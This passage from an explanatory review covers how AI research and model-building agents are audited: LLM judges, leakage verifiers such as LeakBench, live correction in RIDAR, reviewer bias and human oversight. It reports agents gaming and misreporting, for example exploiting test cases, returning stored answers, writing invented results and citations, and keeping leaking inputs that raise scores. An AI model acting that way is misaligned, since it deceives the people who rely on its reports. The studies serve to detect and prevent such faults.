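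The judge in this study is an agent built on Claude Opus 5. It receives the final report, the code, the execution logs and the data files, and it can run its own calculations. It compares what the report claims with what the final version of the code did, ignoring abandoned drafts. For every problem it lists, it has to cite something a person can look up, such as a line in the log, a file name or an exact number. It also searches the log for each source the report cites, to check that the agent under review retrieved it.

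Three experts labelled 50 of the runs, using a list of 45 kinds of failure. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The agent judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 on the specific failures and 0.83 on four broad causes. The same language model scored 0.53 and 0.62 when it read only the transcript and answered in one pass. The agent judge found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 64% for the single pass. This gain cannot all be due to the extra files, because the agent judge also had detailed instructions and could run code.

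According to the judge, the code differed from the method described in the report in 72% of the 800 runs, and in 82.5% the research agent noted a serious flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged. These rates may be too high. A program rejects any analysis from the judge that lists too few problems, normally fewer than 28, and requires at least five more in the next attempt, which encourages false alarms. About one in seven of the judge's labels on the 50 runs also differed from the experts' labels.

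The individual cases are easier to verify. In one, an agent claimed in its report on historical texts that it had checked its results against a catalogue of 30 statements of one kind and 14 of another. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 and 11 features that the agent had scored itself. A separate language-model grader gave the work full marks without comparing the report with the code.

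Another agent had to classify noisy waveforms and generated its own data for the purpose. Each class followed the same formula,

V(t) = A(e^(−t/τ₂) − e^(−t/τ₁))

but had its own range of values for A, τ₁ and τ₂. After adding noise, the agent fitted this formula to each waveform and gave the fitted curve to a neural network. Accuracy rose from 40% to 68.8%, the same gain as in the published study, and the agent took this as confirmation.

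The fitting step recovered the numbers that defined the classes, so it put the label back into the input. Fitting a curve would be a reasonable way to remove noise from real signals known to follow the formula. Here the agent had generated the signals from the formula, so the improvement doesn't show whether fitting would help on real ones. In the report, the matching figures look like a successful replication. The problem is visible only in the code, where the data generator and the fitting step use the same formula.

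### Did the code run the intended method?

When an agent is supposed to reproduce a known method, a checker can compare the code with a specification. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, present ABE-Ralph, a system that first turns the original paper into a machine-readable contract. The contract lists the components the code must contain, the data and training it must use, and the measures and comparisons it must report. Three checks follow:

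- **Numbers:** the new method must beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score must be within a set tolerance of the published one.
- **Meaning:** the logs and results must fit the contract, with no shortcuts such as answers written into the code.
- **Structure:** a program parses the code, looks for the required components and compares which functions call which with the original design.

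The numerical check alone is easy to pass. In one run, an agent had to build a system that retrieves documents and generates an answer from them. When the generator failed to compile, the agent replaced it with an exact-text search. The scores still matched, although the method under test had never run.

Of 30 reproduction attempts, 13 passed all three checks. Of the other 17 attempts, 16 stopped before completing all the required experiments, six silently changed the procedure (for example by training for less time), and five replaced a core part of the method. Some attempts had several of these faults. In four, the code was faithful but the experiment was too small, which reversed the original conclusion.

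Yu and colleagues also switched off each check in turn. With all checks on, the finished projects had an average quality score of 44.2. The score fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check and 5.5 without the check on meaning. This fits the view that plausible numbers are weak evidence, but the score measures project quality, not how many faults the checks found. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the count of 13 cannot validate the checks because a "clean" run is defined as one that passes them.

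Code can also contain the right component without using it. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that had to search for the best setting of a quantum error-correction scheme. The agent's program included a real search but ran it only when an option was turned on. That option was off during grading, so the program returned a stored answer. A structural check would find the search function and the call to it, but only a record of which lines ran would show that the search was skipped.

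### How much should a judge receive?

Logs, code and data from a long project can fill millions of characters, so it matters which parts a judge needs. Kumar and colleagues tested how much the source material helps by giving the same judges the same texts with and without it. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document (0.5 is chance) and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The choice of judge made far less difference than the document did, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

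Irrelevant material can increase a checker's false alarms. One judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer without the source document, 7.5 with it, and 20.9 with an unrelated document of similar length instead.

A correct example can also mislead a judge. A judge of news summaries wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the original article, and 70% when it also had a good summary written by a person, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. But a model audit is more like the news task because there are many sound ways to build a model, and an auditor that compares the code with one approved example might flag every legitimate difference.

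Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, but it raised slightly more false alarms. Requiring it to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

Selecting evidence this way works well for finding claims that the source contradicts, but it would work less well for finding omissions. An experiment that a paper leaves out may not resemble any sentence in the paper, so a search for the log entries closest to each claim could miss the runs that reveal post-hoc selection.

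### What happens when a system acts on the reports

A false alarm wastes a reader's time, but it can do more damage if a program acts on it automatically. Kumar and colleagues tested this by returning the judge's complaints to the language model that had written the answers and letting it revise them once. The model had to follow instructions with checkable requirements (such as a maximum length), answer factual questions and solve arithmetic problems. They scored the results automatically, without a judge.

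| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Exact report from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The source was the instruction in the first task, background knowledge in the second and the problem statement in the third. In the first task, the writer fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when it revised in response to complaints from a judge that did not have the instruction. When it was only told to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported more than half of the 331 as unmet, and the rest were side effects of other edits. In a smaller test with three rounds, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

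This judge had not seen the task at all, which is an extreme case. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's request without the checkable requirements, as if those were in a separate policy document. The share of requirements met still fell by eight points.

A judge that had the source could still do harm. On arithmetic, the writer fixed 23 solutions and broke 29 in response to the judge with the problem statement, because only about a fifth of that judge's complaints were correct. A different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved results on all three tasks when it had the source. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the precision of the reports matters more than how many faults they cover. They reached this explanation after an earlier prediction failed, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds set in advance, so it is less certain than the measured harm.

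These experiments revised text, not prediction models. But a program that tried to fix every problem Astra reported in the stroke study would mostly have changed parts of the models that had no sizeable fault.

### Traces that people cannot see

An auditor can miss some faults that are present in everything it receives, because it converts the evidence into a form that removes them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) study the traces that cameras and image software leave in pixels. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail to save space, and its settings affect the pixels in ways that people rarely notice.

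These traces can predict what a picture shows. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network that learns to match images with captions can therefore do slightly better by recognising the lens.

The team used two measures to test whether image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into embeddings, pick up such traces. One is a linear probe that predicts the camera or compression setting from the embedding. The other tests whether the trace interferes with recognising the subject. A simple classifier labels each test image according to the most similar reference images. In one version, the references from the correct class have the same compression as the test image and all the others have a different one. In the other version, this is reversed. The measure is the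 difference in accuracy:

Δ = | accuracy when the correct class shares the compression − accuracy when the wrong classes share it |

An encoder that ignores compression would score 0.

To find out whether correlations in the training data cause this sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues deliberately created such correlations. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its images had that setting instead of a random one. When the settings were always random, a probe could hardly recover them from the trained network. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the probe did better and Δ increased. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, neither of which the team had linked to the classes.

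When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed in the same way as the training images. A model that used the shortcut would therefore have scored higher on a test set from the same source, as in the example of hospitals A and B.

Natural correlations are weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and compression was only 0.047 in one standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the other. Networks trained on the version with the stronger association were still consistently more sensitive. These networks may also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the cause.

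Developers can reduce the problem without identifying every trace. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey during training made the network less sensitive to compression and camera settings. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. For encoders that were already trained, the team trained an extra linear layer to hide the compression setting, which also reduced sensitivity to other traces. The layer sometimes lowered the accuracy of encoders that had not been very sensitive to begin with.

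Stojnić and colleagues did not test auditors, but their results imply that auditors relying on verbal descriptions of pictures, such as SPELUNKA and SAIA, can miss differences in image compression. "A bird on a branch" describes a photograph equally well at two levels of compression, so the caption omits the difference before the audit begins. The language model behind the auditor may encode the compression internally, as many image encoders do, but this helps only if its output mentions the difference.

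Generating new images may not avoid the problem. The team trained a network on artificial pictures all saved with the same high-quality settings, but it was still about as sensitive to compression as one trained on photographs. They suggest that image generators reproduce the traces in their own training data. If so, SAIA's pictures of suits in offices and suits outdoors could differ in their camera traces as well as their backgrounds.

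Masking does not isolate the trace that camera and file settings leave in an image's pixels, because the trace also runs through the medically relevant part of the image. G-AUDIT cannot test for the trace once someone has deleted the record of those settings, even though it remains in the pixels. ModelAuditor compresses images of all classes in the same way, which can leave the link between the trace and the diagnosis in place.

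A more direct test would re-save healthy patients' images with the compression settings typical of ill patients' images, and vice versa, then check whether the predictions change with the settings. This test is still imperfect, because re-saving an image adds new compression traces and can't restore the detail that the first compression removed.

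## What happens when automated systems both build and check models?

An agent that builds a prediction model usually tries many versions and keeps the one with the highest score. If a fault raises the score, the agent tends to keep versions that contain it. In a closed loop, automated systems build, score and revise models with no person deciding between rounds, so the fault can survive every round. The research systems that picked experiments by their test results made this mistake when choosing between whole experiments, and a model-building agent can make it each time it considers an input.

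### Why a search for higher scores picks leaking inputs

Forward selection is one of the simplest ways to choose a model's inputs. A program starts with none, tries adding each candidate in turn, keeps the one that raises the validation score most, and repeats until no addition helps.

Suppose the model must predict, on the day of admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The hospital's table holds the patient's age and diagnoses on arrival, but also the length of stay and the procedures performed. Staff record these last two later, so they partly reflect how the patient fared, and including them raises the model's score. Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem, because their records contain the same late entries. The score drops only in real use, when those fields are still empty.

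*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested forward selection on artificial hospital data with three leaking inputs. The procedure picked all three in each of ten runs, whether it maximised AUROC or AUPRC. On average, it added the first leaking input at step 2.8 with AUROC and step 2.6 with AUPRC. No language model took part, so the objective alone led the procedure to select the leaking inputs.

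A search that selects models by score favors some leaks more than others because, as Roth found, leaks inflate scores by different amounts. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, obtained a similar ranking on eight datasets. Replacing each category with its average label added 2.4 percentage points of AUROC, selecting columns using all the data added 1.9, and copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data added 1.5. Such a search would tend to keep these faults but would not favor scaling or filling in blanks using all the data, which had almost no effect.

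The gain from averaging labels was entirely false, because Sharma had assigned the categories at random. With logistic regression, the gain reached 5.9 points when each category had about two rows, because a test row's own label then made up much of its category's average. With 50 rows per category, the gain was 0.6 points.

### How LeakBench decides that an input leaks

LeakBench tests whether agents choose inputs that would not be available when the prediction is made, and whether a program can stop them. The task is always to predict death in hospital, but the data and the time of prediction vary.

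| Data | Admissions | Died | Moment of prediction | Leaking inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial records, several hospitals | Generated | about 8% | Admission | Later complications, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, one hospital | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory values, procedures, length of stay |
| Chinese inpatient records, 12 hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.5% | Admission | Later diagnoses, procedures, length of stay |

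The checking program, or verifier, gives every input an availability of 1 if staff record it by the moment of prediction and 0 if they record it later. An agent may also compute new variables from old ones. For these, the rule is

A(derived) = min( A(source 1), A(source 2), … )

A single late source therefore makes the whole variable unavailable. A "risk score" computed from age (1) and length of stay (0) gets min(1, 0) = 0 and counts as a leak. The verifier also treats a variable as unavailable if the agent does not document its sources. In an early trial, this part of the rule caught a leaking input that a Claude model had included in counts it computed itself.

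A simpler defence is to block columns by name, such as "length of stay". Bao and colleagues tested this by renaming the columns without changing the data. One version used codes such as "f_01", and the other gave the leaking columns harmless-sounding names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. Forward selection chose the same columns because it uses only their values. The name filter caught the leak in all ten runs with the original names but in none after the renaming, while the provenance rule caught it every time. The filter also missed a leak that the researchers had mixed into a new variable called "composite_risk".

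Clear input names may still help a language model avoid leaks. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, chose a leaking input in three of five runs with the original names. With codes or misleading names, it did so in all five runs that gave a usable answer, but another five runs gave none, so this evidence is weak.

The verifier also runs five other checks, such as whether the same patient appears in both training and test data and whether the agent reports results for each hospital. Bao and colleagues do not combine the six results into a total, because agents could then optimise the total and make up for a leak by passing other checks.

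### Do agents obey a time limit?

In September 2026, Bao and colleagues gave the artificial task to two hosted models, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Each agent explored the data with Python and then chose its inputs. When told to maximise AUROC, with no mention of when the prediction would take place, both models leaked in 10 of 10 runs. When also told to predict at admission and use no later information, both leaked in 0 of 10, though the 95% confidence interval for zero leaks in ten runs extends to 31%.

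The DeepSeek result comes from a second attempt. In the first, seven of the ten runs without the time limit gave no usable answer, so the team allowed the agent more steps. The usable answers from the first attempt showed the same pattern, with leaks in all three runs without the limit and in none of the eight with it.

Bao and colleagues attribute the unconstrained result to a badly specified objective rather than disobedience, because nobody had told the agents what was off limits. A careful modeller might still have asked when the prediction had to be made. Claude Fable 5.1 did not leak in any of its six runs, three without the time limit and three with it. It first confirmed that the suspect inputs raised the AUROC, then left them out because a hospital would not have them at admission. The model ran in different software from the other two, and three runs per condition are very few,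 but they show that not every agent uses a leak that raises its score.

Older models were less obedient. The table gives the number of leaking runs out of ten in August 2026.

| Instruction | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUROC | 10 | 10 |
| Also predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 |
| The same, with notice that a verifier will check for leakage | 5 | 0 |
| Maximise AUROC, then revise after the verifier's feedback | 0 | 0 |

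Nobody can recheck these runs because the raw logs no longer exist. The software and settings also changed between August and September, so the newer models may not be the only reason obedience improved.

In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) gave agents a harder instruction than leaving out a column. They asked for a skin-cancer classifier that works equally well on light and dark skin. When the prompt suggested specific methods, all seven classifiers built by the agent AIDE included a fairness intervention, but the gap between skin tones did not shrink. For the darkest skin, the AUROC was often close to that of random guessing, and giving those images more weight did not fix this. The agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1. In some early runs, a software bug prevented any classifier from running,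 and AIDE still wrote a final report with invented results.

### Why AUROC shows so little of the gain

On MIMIC-IV, the leaking inputs raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07. The AUPRC rose more because deaths are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a model without leaks flags 80% of those who die and 10% of those who survive. It flags 160 patients correctly and 980 wrongly, so its precision is 14%. If a leak cuts the false-positive rate to 2%, the wrong flags fall to 196 and precision rises to 45%. Even if the false-positive rate fell by the same eight percentage points at every level of recall, the AUROC would rise by only 0.08.

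Someone comparing models by AUROC could therefore mistake a leak for an ordinary improvement. The jump is easier to see in AUPRC. On the Chinese records, a model that Qwen2.5-14B built had an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the leaking inputs. Switching to AUPRC helps a person looking for leaks, but it doesn't stop an agent from using them to maximize its score. The larger gain is also a larger reward, and forward selection picked the leaks under both measures.

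### Which feedback removes a leak?

To compare several kinds of feedback, Bao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B a model with three leaking inputs and let it revise the model for up to three rounds. They ran each version of the experiment three times.

| Feedback | Runs that removed all leaks | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a chance to try again | 0 of 3 | 3 |
| A bare warning that the model failed the check | 0 of 3 | 3 |
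| The principle that inputs must exist at the time of prediction | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| The names of the leaking inputs | 3 of 3 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-14B was warned that something was wrong but not told what the problem was, and the warning failed. A notice about the verifier had helped in August, but those agents already had the time limit, so the notice only gave them a reason to stay within it.

When the feedback gave only the principle, the agent had to work out which inputs violated it. In two of the three runs it was overcautious and also dropped some valid inputs. The average AUPRC was 0.226, compared with 0.261 when the feedback named the leaking variables, which left the agent little to do except delete them.

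A program can delete the flagged inputs without the agent. When the verifier dropped every flagged input and retrained the model, no leak remained in any of ten runs, and the AUPRC was 0.277. A hosted DeepSeek agent that revised its own model after specific feedback reached 0.269 in three runs. Bao and colleagues conclude that the language model's revisions were unnecessary on this task. They suggest that an agent could still be useful where the repair needs a redesign, or where nobody has listed the forbidden inputs, but they have not tested this on current models.

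### What the verifier takes on trust

The verifier made no mistakes on 90 test cases. But the same team wrote the rule, the cases and the correct answers, so this result shows that the program applies the rule as intended, not that the rule is right. Independent experts have not validated any of the rules, including, for the real hospital data, the basic judgement of which fields are available at the moment of prediction. A study with clinicians and statisticians is under way, and Bao and colleagues describe LeakBench as a testbed until that study is finished.

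The provenance rule also depends on honest documentation. If an agent leaves out a variable's sources, the variable fails, but if it falsely lists only harmless sources, the variable passes. A loop that rewards passing could therefore favour false declarations, though Bao and colleagues did not observe agents learning to make them. Where the agent writes code, the system can instead work out the sources from the code that ran. The system still misses leaks in preprocessing, such as scaling computed from all the data, and errors in how the task defines the outcome.

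Deliberately corrupting the verifier's reports did not cause a cascade of new faults. The repairs left a leak in place only if the verifier had missed it, and removed a valid input only if the verifier had wrongly flagged it. The repairs in this experiment followed a fixed rule, whereas a language model that rewrites a whole answer can break other parts of it, as happened in Kumar and colleagues' revision experiments.

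The same kind of tracing works for training examples. In a case from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent compared several ways of training a classifier and chose one with an accuracy of 75.00%, against 71.67% for the baseline. The chosen method added 80 training examples, eight of which were slightly altered copies of validation records. When the agent had to trace where the extra examples came from, it found the copies, told the user and kept the baseline. The copies made the comparison unfair, though nobody measured how much of the gain came from them.

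### When the builder designs its own test

An agent that decides how to split the data controls the check as well as the model. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built models on disguised market data and stated the scores they expected. The data came in consecutive periods called eras. Neighbouring eras were nearly identical and their 20-day targets overlapped, so holding out eras at random left near-copies of the test data in the training set. In 26 of the 28 runs that split the data this way, the agent's expected score exceeded its real score by more than 0.2.

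In one group of tasks, Claude Sonnet held out random eras for testing in 18 of 35 runs, Claude Opus in five and Claude Fable in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the overlap and kept neighbouring eras apart. When the prompt prescribed a gap between training and test eras, no claimed score exceeded the real one by more than 0.049. Fixing the test in advance removed nearly all of the exaggeration, even though the agents still built the models.

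Leakage can also enter through what an agent remembers or looks up. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that many agents search the web or keep notes from earlier competitions, and that these sources may include the winning solution to the competition they are now attempting. Excluding that competition by name is not enough, because a later edition may reuse its code. Such concerns are one reason MLE-bench, a widely used test built from 75 Kaggle competitions, no longer accepts new leaderboard results. Jin and colleagues gave an agent lessons only from competitions that the test tasks could not have influenced. Its average score still more than doubled, so agents can benefit from experience without leaked answers.

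### Does a builder learn its reviewer's biases?

Many systems use a language model as the reviewer, and its judgement has biases that a fixed rule does not. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, explains why a high rating is weak evidence that work is correct when similar models write and judge it. Language models tend to rate text more highly when they find it predictable, and their training makes them produce text that they find predictable. The judge therefore rewards a quality close to the one the writer already maximises.

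Selection can produce a similar effect without any training. Suppose a reviewer's score is the model's true quality plus a bias that depends on the model's style, and that the two are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of ten candidates will score about 2.2 above average, but half of that will be bias, because candidates that happen to suit the reviewer are more likely to win. If the same reviewer checks the winner again, it will give it the same score. A second reviewer with unrelated biases would on average score the winner only 1.1 above average.

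When automated systems both build and check models, the usual response is to add a check from outside that loop. Ding and colleagues argue that the common alternatives achieve less. Panels and debates are vulnerable to the kind of shared errors that Kohli measured among judges, and calibration, which states how uncertain a judge is, adds no new evidence about the work. The best remedy is a check whose result the builder cannot write itself, such as a test that runs the code or a measurement on new data. Mathematicians have such a check in proof checkers, which accept a proof only if every step is valid.

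Such checks are still rare in automated research. The survey examined nine systems that run a full closed loop, and only one, CAMEO, had an externally validated check inside the loop. CAMEO is a materials-science system that predates language-model agents.

An outside check also loses its value if the builder keeps using it. An agent that uses test results to choose the next version of its model can pick one that scored well by chance, as Roth's experiment with random seeds showed. LeakBench therefore uses its final test data only once, after the agent has finished. The provenance rule is safer to use repeatedly during development because its result does not depend on the model's score, but false declarations can still make that result wrong.

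### RIDAR corrects agents while they work

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, tested whether a reviewer can correct research agents during a run. They deliberately made cheating possible in their tasks by putting the held-out test files in the agent's workspace, with an instruction not to use them to develop the method.

RIDAR has one version for finished runs and one for runs in progress. In the first, a model called the analyser reads the log piece by piece and proposes violations, and a verifier accepts or rejects them and looks for more. The two roles use models from different developers, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so that a model does not approve its own reasoning. On 60 runs that 17 AI researchers had labelled, 87% of this version's findings matched a label, and it found 83% of the labelled violations.

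The researchers then applied it to 300 unlabelled runs and found violations in all but one. On the MLE-bench tasks, 88% of runs exploited test cases or gamed the program that scored them. The most common violations overall were misleading reports of results and inflated claims about the contribution, which together made up 58% of the findings.

The version for runs in progress uses only the analyser, which processes the log as it grows. A simple program passes the problems it flags to the agent. When the agent tries to finish, the program keeps the session open until the analyser has processed the rest of the log and the agent has had a chance to make corrections. Siow and colleagues repeated 60 of the runs with this help, and the average number of violations left at the end fell by 37%, from 14.9 to 9.4. Most of the improvement came from fewer invented citations, misrepresented citations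 and misleading reports.

The final count of violations was only partly independent of the feedback, because GLM-5.3 gave the agents their feedback and also proposed most of the violations in the count, using the same list of questions. Some of the drop could have come from agents removing the faults that GLM-5.3 detects and leaving others in place. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the proposals and searched for omissions, which limits this risk, but no person labelled the 60 repeated runs. The corrected agents also had extra rounds to revise, and no comparison group had the extra rounds without the specific complaints.

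In eight of the 60 pairs, the corrected run ended with more violations than the original. Siow and colleagues examined the 67 violations left in those eight runs. The analyser had missed 85% of them during the run, and its feedback on another 10% came too late. Only 4.5% remained because the agent received feedback but did not fully repair the fault. In these runs, at least, missed violations were a bigger problem than agents failing to act on feedback.

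### A system that revises its own measures

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, November 2026) describes a system that also corrects its own evaluation. Ren and Ahn tried it on SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates, using 8,537 exchanges with real users. SharpInsight writes reports and does not build prediction models, but the same problem arises when builder and reviewer share a bias.

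The system has two loops. The outer loop turns findings into proposed fixes and compares each new version of the agent with the old one before release. The inner loop checks the measures themselves and changes or removes those that fail. Language models answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether an answer contradicts itself, and fixed rules turn these answers into results. When Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the narrow questions separately, the results for how a conversation went agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.63 when the two models judged the conversation directly.

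A question stays in use only if the two models agree on it with a kappa of at least 0.60. Ren and Ahn acknowledge that this makes the results more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Both models also come from the same developer. One discarded question asked whether SharpInsight had overclaimed; Opus had found 53 cases and Sonnet 15. Discarding the disputed questions cut the number of conduct problems from 63 to 14, but nobody had established which model was right, so some of the discarded problems may have been real.

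Another correction shows why agreement cannot replace a check of the evidence. To save money, the first version gave the evaluators only the beginning and end of long answers. A check showed that this was about 6% of a typical long report. Of 20 long reports, 18 seemed free of contradictions when judged on the shortened text, but only one was when judged on the full text.

The inner loop also tests whether a measure rewards failure. After a failed exchange, 79.1% of users came back within seven days, compared with 60.4% otherwise, partly because people returned to repeat the failed request. An agent optimised for this return rate, which had looked like a sign of satisfaction, would have gained by failing. Ren and Ahn now leave out visits made to repeat a failed request, which brings the figures to 47.5% after a failed exchange and 55.7% otherwise. They concede that the new definition itself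 produces part of this change.

To test the comparison between versions, Ren and Ahn split the users at random into two halves thousands of times. Both halves used the same agent, so every reported difference was a false alarm. A standard test that treated each exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift the averages. A test that grouped exchanges by user, with adjusted thresholds, did so in 4.5%, but its sensitivity was low. When Ren and Ahn planted defects in one half of the data, the rate of failed exchanges had to almost double, from 3.6% to 6.8%, before the test caught the rise 80% of the time. For repeated requests, the rate had to rise from about 14% to 32%.

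All of this happened offline, on stored conversations. Ren and Ahn had not yet connected the automatic triggers, a set of human reference answers or the release check to the live service, and none of the three proposed fixes had gone through a real release. The outer loop has therefore never run in full, and there is no evidence yet on whether it improves the agent. RIDAR's agents received corrections only within a single run. Neither study followed a builder through repeated rounds of selection by the same reviewer, which would give the reviewer's biases the most time to accumulate.

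## What should people check, and does their oversight work?

Automated checks depend on decisions that people make beforehand. LeakBench's verifier, for example, rejects inputs that staff record too late, but only because someone listed when each field becomes available. People set the rules before an audit starts, judge the findings as they come in, and decide at the end whether anyone may use the model. Each of these tasks takes knowledge that an auditor seldom finds in the data, the code or the model.

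Whoever sets an audit's rules has to know how the records were created. For example, a file may show when a laboratory finished a blood test but not when the doctor received the result, which is the earliest a model could use it. Whoever sets the rules also has to specify which features are sound evidence of the disease.

People who review an audit's findings have to tell faults from legitimate patterns. A program can detect that a model relies on chest drains or on heart failure, but a reviewer needs medical knowledge to see that the first is a shortcut and the second may be sound evidence.

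Whether a model should be used depends on the setting. A model that relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs might be acceptable for sorting old images but dangerous in an emergency department. Someone also has to weigh missed cases against false alarms for the clinic that would use the model, have the power to refuse it, and take responsibility for the outcome.

### Putting the experts at the start

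Discussions of oversight usually distinguish a human in the loop, who approves individual decisions, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and steps in when needed. In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) argues that neither is enough for testing AI agents before release. Reviewing every conversation for every new version is slow, expensive and inconsistent, and a person who only monitors depends on the system to raise the right warnings.

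The proposed alternative is a "human on the bridge", who works mostly before testing begins. Experts describe the field, choose which measures matter most, set the scoring rules, and add test scenarios for risks that the standard library does not cover. Language models then put the agent under pressure in long conversations, and other models score the transcripts and vote again where they disagree. After that, people mainly confirm sensitive cases.

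The experts' preparation shapes every later test, so it is a good use of scarce expertise. But any mistake they make carries through as well, and nobody is assigned to catch it later. Bousetouane works at the company behind ProofAgent. The experiments compare large and small models as testers, so they do not show how much the experts' preparation contributes.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system with an autonomous mode in which no person checks the rules. Agents choose an open research problem, write the program that scores solutions, and then search for a better solution than the best one known. Three automated checks replace human approval. The system runs the scoring program on cases with known answers, another agent tries to trick it, and a third agent recomputes the final result without seeing it.

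In one of three autonomous runs, the score was reversed, and all three checks missed it. The checks test whether the program accepts valid solutions and rejects invalid ones, but not whether it ranks better solutions higher. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in a chip-design task, but noticed it and cancelled the launch before any agent started work.

### What an expert adds to a verifier

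Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compared a person and an agent at writing the rules. Each built a verifier that reads a web-browsing agent's actions and screenshots and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. After each change, they compared the verifier's verdicts on 140 recorded tasks with labels from human experts.

The human expert, the paper's first author, ran 32 experiments over three weeks and reached a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. The research agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, started with the expert's program, stripped of all instructions to the language model, and the general design principles the expert had worked out. Its kappa levelled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day. Rosset and colleagues describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is nearer 80% of 0.7.

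The expert's largest gains came from changes to the structure of the verifier. The team informally estimated that about half of the total gain came from better rubrics, the lists of criteria for each task. Early rubrics often contained requirements that no user had stated. One deducted points for omitting a course's start date and syllabus, when the user had only asked the agent to find the course.

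The expert made the verifier write each rubric from the task alone, before it saw the agent's actions, so that it could not fit the criteria to them. The expert also had it score the agent's conduct separately from the outcome, because an agent can do everything right and still fail because a website blocks it.

The research agent mostly made small, cautious edits. The experiment's rules may have encouraged this, since the system automatically undid any change that raised the false-positive rate. When the agent started from the expert's finished version instead, it beat the expert's best score. Its most useful change was to show the rubric score to the part of the verifier that makes the final decision.

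Some of these later gains were no larger than the random variation between runs. The agent rejected one set of edits, then accepted the same edits after it reran the existing version unchanged and found that that version's earlier score had been high by chance. The team also used the same 140 tasks to guide the changes and to measure the result, which is a form of selection on the test set. With only one expert and one agent, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the difference in the kinds of change they made is informative.

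The human labels were not a fixed standard either. On 106 other tasks, outside annotators judged whether each task had succeeded, both before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed about 17% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure, and their agreement with the verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63.

Rosset and colleagues attribute these changes to failures that the annotators had at first overlooked. That is plausible, because the verifier points to evidence in the screenshots, but people also tend to accept confident suggestions, and the study cannot separate the two effects. This matters because the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, relies on verdicts the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's output. Before they saw it, they agreed with each other at 0.57 but with the verifier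 at only 0.39.

### Do reviewers find more with an audit agent?

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant helps people judge research. The DiscoveryAgent system carries out computational research and records every step. Its audit agent, a language model, searches those records and answers a reviewer's questions about them.

Eight machine-learning researchers reviewed the same paper, which described DiscoveryAgent's attempt to predict how mutations affect proteins. The team running the study had planted 36 false statements about the code or logs, after discarding candidates that were too obvious or nearly impossible to find. It randomly split the reviewers into two groups and gave each reviewer up to an hour.

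| | Paper and code | Paper, code, full records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Planted errors found per person, of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but the comparison is not a fair test of the audit agent alone, because its users also had the full records and the other group was not allowed any AI tools. Many reviewers today would at least give the code to an ordinary coding assistant, and the study does not show how much better the audit agent is than such an assistant.

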